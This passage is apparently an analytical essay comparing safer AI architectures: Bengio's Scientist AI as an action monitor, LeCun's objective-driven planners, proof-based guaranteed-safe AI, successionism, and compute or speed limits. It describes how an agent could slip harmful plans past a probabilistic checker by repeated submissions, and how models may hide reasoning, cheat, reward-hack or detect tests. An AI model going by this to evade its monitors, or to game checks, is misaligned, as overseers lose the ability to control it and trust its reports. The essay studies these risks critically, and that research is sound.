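The winner could try to make *s* larger by proving, as Sotala suggested, that a redesign would leave its aims unchanged. Such a proof requires an exact statement of the aims, which the winner may not have if they are spread across the parameters of a neural network. It could instead confine a successor and test it, but then, like Vinge's jailers, it would be guarding a mind better than its own. A cautious winner might settle for improvements that can't affect its aims, such as faster chips or a better program for multiplying matrices, which would make it more efficient but leave its judgement poor.

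A crude AI might also fail to notice its own flaws. Wasted computation is easy to detect, because a system can time its own programs and measure how much electricity they use. Errors of judgement are easy to detect when their consequences appear soon. An AI that managed farms would find out every autumn whether it had predicted the harvest correctly. It would learn far less about whether its defences would work against an epidemic that comes once in a century, and the first clear test of them might destroy it.

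Bad aims are even harder for an AI to detect in itself. The program that turned away a hospital's most expensive patients, for example, would count each refusal as a success.

A winning AI that was willing to redesign itself but had poor judgement could even make itself worse. If real improvements were rare and its tests let through some bad redesigns, most of the redesigns it adopted would be bad, as a weak solver with an imperfect verifier submits mostly wrong answers. On tasks with measurable results, it could avoid most of these mistakes by running the old and new versions side by side. This comparison would not help where it used the same faulty judgement to make decisions and to assess them.

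When an AI gains power through adoption, people may still decide whether to replace it. So far, they have replaced individual models quickly. In less than 18 months, o3's price for science questions became far too high to compete with GPT-5.6 Luna's, and a business can often change models by editing a few lines of code. The underlying architecture has lasted much longer. Most leading language models still use the Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. Some flaws could outlast even the architecture. Developers often train a new model partly on the output of an older one, so a bias in the older model's answers can pass to a successor that is faster, cheaper and otherwise better designed.

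## Whether designers should seek better architectures first

Designers who seek a better architecture may want different things. An AI that plans delivery routes using half the fuel is more capable, and one that warns its owners when it is unsure is safer. Some people also hope to build an AI so admirable that it would deserve to succeed humanity. Progress towards one of these goals can set back another, because a system with bad aims becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable.

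### An AI that predicts but does not act

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proposed separating understanding from action with a "Scientist AI" that estimates how likely statements are to be true but has no goals of its own. They argue that the usual training methods produce goals nobody chose. A model trained to imitate people may copy their drive to survive, and one trained with rewards may find ways of getting them that its developers never intended.

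*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes two main changes to training. The first is to label most statements in the training text as claims, so "The Earth is flat" becomes "someone wrote that the Earth is flat", with the source and date. Only things like proofs, direct measurements and the output of computer programs are labelled as facts. To explain why someone wrote the sentence, the model has to estimate, among other things, whether the Earth really is flat. Users can then ask it what is true, whereas an ordinary language model has learned what people would say.

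Second, developers judge the model only by how well it explains a fixed set of past data, not by what happens after it answers. This kind of training does not reward a weather model for predicting a storm in order to empty the roads.

Bengio and colleagues want scientists to use such a predictor in research, including research on building safer superintelligence. Its first use would be to check other AI systems. Before an agent acted, the predictor would estimate the probability of harm, and a separate program would block the action if the estimate exceeded a limit people had set.

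A fast agent could get past such a check by trying repeatedly. If the check wrongly approved one harmful plan in 10,000, at random, an agent that submitted 100,000 harmful plans would almost certainly get one through. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Bengio acknowledged that a clever agent might search for actions the check misjudges. He proposes that the predictor also estimate how reliable its own answers are, so that the system can reject doubtful cases. At a later stage, he wants to build the agent from the same predictor, so that the agent is no cleverer than the system checking it.

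The formal argument for safety begins with the claim that serious harm would require many coordinated wrong answers. Among all possible predictors with a given level of error, only a tiny fraction *R* would make exactly those mistakes. Training might increase that fraction by a factor of up to *C*, so:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

If *R* were one in a trillion and *C* a million, the probability would be at most one in a million. If *C* could be as large as a trillion, the limit would be 1, which offers no protection. Bengio and colleagues argue that *C* should be small because nothing in the training rewards harmful consequences. That is plausible, but it needs to be tested with measurements on real systems.

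The argument also covers only hidden goals in the predictor itself. It does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or larger agents that include the predictor, according to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). A user could turn an unguarded Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve a goal, taking that action and reporting what happened.

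If the design works, faster hardware would make it safer. Bengio and colleagues note that its training problem has a single best solution, and more computation should bring the system closer to it. They contrast this with evidence that current systems become more prone to deception as developers train them with more computation.

The project is still at an early stage. LawZero, the non-profit Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025, announced in September 2026 that Canada and Germany had committed up to C$300 million (LawZero, 2026). It plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports. The 2026 paper specifies what the labelling software must do but does not provide a finished method. Bengio plans to train small models, with fewer than 10 billion parameters, from scratch and to retrain larger existing ones. Retraining is much cheaper, but the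 mathematical guarantees apply only to models trained from scratch.

### An AI with explicit objectives

Yann LeCun, who won the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, mainly wants AI to be better at planning. In a 2022 paper, he argued that a system able to reason and act in the real world needs a world model to predict the results of its actions. In his design, the system predicts the results of several possible courses of action, scores them against objectives its designers have written, and takes the one with the best score.

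Suppose a warehouse robot can carry a crate past some workers in 60 seconds or go around them in 90. Its designers count a collision as equal to 10,000 seconds of lost time. If the robot predicts a 1% chance of a collision on the short route, that route costs:

60 + 0.01 × 10,000 = 160

The robot therefore takes the longer route. LeCun regards such built-in objectives as a source of safety, because the system has to take them into account every time it acts. But if the world model put the chance of a collision at 0.1%, the short route's cost would be only 70 and the robot would take it. The objective therefore protects the workers only when the model predicts the chance of a collision accurately.

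Choosing the objectives is also hard. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, objected in 2023 that LeCun's paper did not explain how to write objectives that would keep a very capable system from harming people. For example, a penalty for manipulating voters is harder to state than a penalty for collisions.

LeCun prefers a kind of world model called a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It predicts a compact summary of the next scene instead of every pixel, so a model for driving could ignore the movement of individual leaves. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) reports a new version that raised success from 28.6% to 89.7% on tasks involving physical contact and from 10.9% to 46.2% on longer tasks. It also planned 32.3 times as fast. These are large improvements, but the comparison is with earlier JEPAs, and the new version still failed more than half of the longer tasks.

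*A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun considers language models a dead end. A 2024 study described in *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026) offers some evidence for part of his criticism. A model that learned from turn-by-turn directions for New York taxis could suggest reasonable routes but did badly when it had to make a detour. However, language models have since carried out long projects such as the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, so "dead end" is too strong, at least for work on a computer. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom 蒋 quotes, doubts that researchers know what a world model should represent or whether having one would produce general intelligence.

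AMI Labs, the company LeCun founded after leaving Meta, has raised $1.03 billion, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). In September, its vice-president for world models said it was in a "research and building phase", ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026) reports. If the company succeeds, it will probably produce more capable robots and planners. Whether they are safer will depend on the objectives their owners choose.

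### An AI with proofs of safety

David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Bengio, proposed a stricter standard in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their approach combines a mathematical model of the AI's surroundings, a precise statement of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks a proof that the AI will stay within those limits, or that the probability of exceeding them is below a certain figure.

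For an insulin pump, for example, the mathematical model describes how food and insulin change a patient's blood sugar, and the safety rule sets the lowest acceptable level. A proof could then show that the pump's program follows the rule after any meal up to a certain size. If the model leaves out exercise, the proof no longer applies when the patient runs a marathon.

This approach could make good use of fast but unreliable AI. Checking a proof usually takes far less work than finding one, so people could use a slow, simple checker they trust to supervise a fast system they don't trust.

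AI has become much better at writing proofs, and the Fermat project suggests that writing long ones may not be the main obstacle for much longer. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has funded a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, to develop the approach. But a proof needs an exact statement of what is to be proved. Mathematicians had one for Fermat's theorem, but nobody has one for what it means for an AI to treat a patient with respect or leave a democracy intact.

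Bengio told 80,000 Hours that writing such a definition of harm is "essentially impossible" where people and society are involved. Scientist AI avoids the problem by judging harm in ordinary language and giving a less certain answer when the meaning is unclear. It covers many more situations but can't offer the certainty of a proof. Proofs are most promising for software, medical devices and power grids, where engineers can describe the dangers precisely. Protecting these systems would also remove some of the easiest ways for a fast, crude AI to gain power.

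### An AI that deserves to replace people

A few people think that humans should eventually give way to AI if it is worthy of succeeding them. The AI researcher Andrew Critch named this view successionism. It can mean that AI should make the important decisions, or that a future containing only AI could be at least as good as one with people in it. Sutton has said that people should prepare for AI to succeed them and not fear it. The writer Daniel Faggella argues that humans can't expect to stay in charge forever and should try to create a "worthy successor" whose experiences and abilities go far beyond theirs.

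Successionists often appeal to the history of people extending moral concern to those they had once excluded. If an AI could suffer or enjoy its life, it would be hard to explain why its welfare should count for nothing just because it ran on silicon. Human control might cause enormous suffering if people owned billions of such minds and treated them badly.

Critics answer that people can care about AI without giving up on humanity. They also distrust reducing all value to one quality, such as complexity or intelligence. By one common mathematical definition, the most complex string of symbols is random noise, and nobody would want to fill the universe with that. One critic compares successionists to someone who offers to replace a forest with plastic trees that are greener than real ones. A defender replied that a real improvement would keep what people love about forests, with taller trees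 and no ticks. This is a fair reply to the analogy, but people can visit the new forest and change their minds, which they could not do after they had died out.

It is also unclear how anyone would recognise a worthy heir. Language models learn from human descriptions of joy and grief, so a model could write movingly about feelings whether or not it had any. In his 2014 book, Bostrom imagines a society full of technological marvels in which nobody is conscious, and compares it to a Disneyland without children. A crude AI that won because of its speed might produce such a society, so successionists have as much reason as anyone to oppose it.

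Waiting would make little difference on the timescale that successionists usually have in mind. If a good civilisation could last a billion years, a century's delay would lose one ten-millionth of that time, so it would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of a good outcome by more than about 0.00001%. The delay would matter much more to people alive today, some of whom might die of diseases that an advanced AI could have cured.

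### A better design could arrive too suddenly

Searching for a better architecture might cause the disaster it is meant to prevent. In *Foom and Doom* (2025), Byrnes argues that the cortex uses a fairly simple, general learning method, and that AI researchers may eventually find something similar. An AI built this way could match people with far less computation than language models need.

Byrnes expects the new method to look unimportant until shortly before it becomes dangerous. He guesses that once it does anything impressive, researchers might need only 0 to 30 person-years of further work to reach superintelligence. A team of 60 could do 30 person-years in six months if the work divided evenly. Governments and rival developers would have little time to respond, and a chip shortage would not slow the team down much.

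One objection is that neuroscientists have studied the brain for decades without finding such a method, so there is no reason to expect it soon. One reply is that experiments using as much computation as a human brain have only recently become affordable. By one rough estimate, a human brain does the equivalent of 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP of learning in a lifetime. In 2025, that much computation cost about $200,000, and the price might fall to $30,000 within five years. Many small groups could then test ideas that only large companies could afford to test before.

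Even so, a small group working in a basement might not have enough computing power. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed would need about 24 years to perform 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, while a thousand of them would need about nine days. The group would have to rent a cluster or find a method that learned with much less computation than a brain uses.

Another objection is that GPUs are inefficient at running irregularly connected networks like the brain. Some designs also show their advantages only above a certain size. Transformers, for example, overtook convolutional networks only once image tasks became difficult enough. If the same were true of a brain-like method, a couple of GPUs would not be enough to make it dangerous.

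These objections make it less likely that someone could build a superintelligence in a basement, but they are weaker against a company with thousands of chips building one. The steady improvement of language models is also limited evidence against Byrnes's prediction, because he expects a break from that trend. If that break came, the hardware overhang could let the company run its new system at great scale almost immediately.

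A sudden transition would leave less time to correct mistakes. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, who study how to reduce long-term risks, argue that in a slow transition, safety researchers could work on real systems instead of guessing what they would be like. Public concern could also spread, perhaps leading to hundreds of times as much safety work as before. Competitors would have more time to catch up, so a single faulty system would be less likely to control everything.

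Cotton-Barratt and Ord point out that people would find a brain-like AI harder to understand and control than one with clear parts, but the AI might also have more trouble understanding itself, which could slow its attempts at self-improvement. A better-organised architecture might therefore be easier both for people to inspect and for the AI to upgrade.

The danger is greatest in research on efficient general learning. Scientist AI would mostly reuse existing networks and training techniques, and proof systems can improve without making an AI learn faster. Someone who wants safer designs could therefore support work on either one without looking for the method Byrnes fears. Keeping the safety work separate from that search would be harder if Bengio is right that more honest reasoning also makes AI more capable.

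### Reasoning that people can read

Many current models write out part of their reasoning in ordinary words before they answer. People and monitoring programs can read it and sometimes notice that a model is planning to cheat. A more efficient design might not produce this readable reasoning.

Words carry little information from one step of a calculation to the next. A token chosen from a list of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while 4,096 internal numbers at 16 bits each can hold 65,536 bits, nearly 4,000 times as many. A model that passed these numbers directly to its next step might need fewer steps to think, but nobody could simply read what it was thinking. Planning in a JEPA has the same drawback because it uses compact summaries that are not in words.

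Readable reasoning already has limits. A model may leave out what really determined its answer, or write an explanation that merely sounds good. Bengio wants Scientist AI to break its reasoning into separate statements, each with a probability that others can check, but beliefs the model never put into words could remain hidden. Even so, a designer who replaced today's readable models with a more efficient but opaque architecture would lose a useful warning system, perhaps before anyone had a substitute.

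### Limiting speed or scale instead

Some people have argued that, instead of waiting, developers should always build the most powerful AI that existing chips allow. They say this would prevent a large stock of unused computing power from accumulating and give society time to adapt to each small improvement. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave a version of this argument in 2023.

Yudkowsky and Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reject this argument for racing ahead in the online supplement to their book, under the heading *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?* They think small improvements could suddenly have large effects once AI reaches certain levels of ability. For example, an AI that needed nearly every chip in the world might find a far more efficient method and soon run as a thousand copies. Using all the hardware would not have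 prevented this jump, because the first AI's inefficiency would itself have been the overhang.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that building powerful AI as early as possible does not teach anyone how to give it good aims. They also note that Altman later greatly expanded the supply of computing hardware, which undermines the case for racing to use it up. Advocates of racing are right, though, that a badly planned pause could be dangerous. If the world's computing power tripled every year, a three-year pause in training that left the chip factories running would end with 27 times as much computing power. A pause that also limited new chips would avoid most of this problem.

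Limits on speed would give people more time to react. The StarCraft experiment suggested that a long enough delay can make an AI much less effective in a real-time contest. The owner of a slowed model could run more copies to make up the lost throughput, but not the lost serial speed. A speed limit would therefore help much more against a sudden attack than against the gradual replacement of workers. Anyone who broke the limit would gain a speed advantage over those who obeyed it.

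A limit on the computation used in training is easier to define, but it becomes weaker as methods improve. If better methods reduce the computation needed sixfold a year, a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would have to fall to about 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> after one year and 2.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> after two to hold ability constant. A brain-like AI that needed only 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP would use less than 1/300 of the computation the original limit allows. Research on efficient designs can therefore weaken such limits, even if the researchers intend to make AI safer.

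Altman and Greg Brockman, another founder of OpenAI, suggested limiting how far AI may exceed human ability, similar to Pachocki's proposal for common limits. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, The Next Web reported in November 2026. Such a limit would apply to any architecture, however little computation it used.

The difficulty is measuring ability. Kaplan objected that the proposed measure, how well a model predicts text, would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which Bengio considers especially dangerous. A laboratory might then stay within the limit and still build a less safe system. It would be better to use several tests, including tests of hacking and AI research, and to change them often.

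According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, more than 1,350 employees of leading AI developers have signed *Pacing the frontier*, a statement that calls for an international effort to create the technical and political tools needed to control the pace of AI development. Slower development would give researchers more time to find safer designs, and a safe design that people find useful would make it easier for governments to restrict dangerous ones.

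### When seeking a better design helps

A better design has to be ready before a crude one becomes too powerful to replace. Bengio told 80,000 Hours in April 2026 that a version of Scientist AI able to act as an agent might take years rather than months. Wiblin, the interviewer, mentioned critics who fear that it will arrive too late because the leading systems are advancing quickly and are expensive to match. LawZero therefore plans to release the checking system first, even if early versions do not meet all the conditions of the mathematical argument. Such a check, though imperfect, could be more useful next year than a perfect architecture ten years later.

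Competitors also have to adopt Scientist AI. Bengio told Fortune (2026) that many leaders of AI companies share his concerns but believe they must stay at the frontier to do any good. Wiblin suggested that if Scientist AI were more capable, companies would already be investing in it. Bengio answered that they did not yet understand the proposal, partly because he had not published the mathematics, and that competition left them little attention for anything new. He published the mathematics in July, so continued lack of interest would now count somewhat more against his answer.

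An addition to existing systems is easier to adopt than a new kind of model. Banks and armies might accept a less capable system if it were more reliable, since a single bad action could do them great harm. A company that was behind with current methods would also risk less by trying a different one. Bengio would prefer that a coalition of democratic countries fund the most advanced systems under a treaty its members could verify. This could reduce the pressure to race, although a coalition powerful enough to do so might also abuse its power.

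The cost in speed and computation has to be small. If methods improve sixfold a year, a safety feature that doubles the computation needed sets its developer back by:

log 2 / log 6 ≈ 0.39 years, or a little under five months

That is about how far the best model of late 2025 was ahead of the tenth-best. A leading developer could add such a feature and still roughly match the tenth-best model, but a feature that required ten times the computation would set it back by more than a year. Scientist AI could do some of its work in parallel. Considering 20 possible explanations of an action at once would need more chips but take little longer than considering one.

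Finally, people need a way to check whether the design is better. Efficiency is easy to measure, but honesty is much harder to test because some advanced models detect when they are being tested and behave differently. LawZero intends to train small models with its own method and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data.

In its early experiments, most of the openly available models it tried lost points on standard tests after even a little further training of any kind, which suggests that their developers had tuned them to those tests. A lower score after retraining might therefore reflect the loss of that tuning rather than a loss of ability. Researchers will need new tests that the developers haven't seen. They will also have to repeat the tests on larger models, because a method that keeps a model with 10 billion parameters honest may fail on one with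 a trillion.
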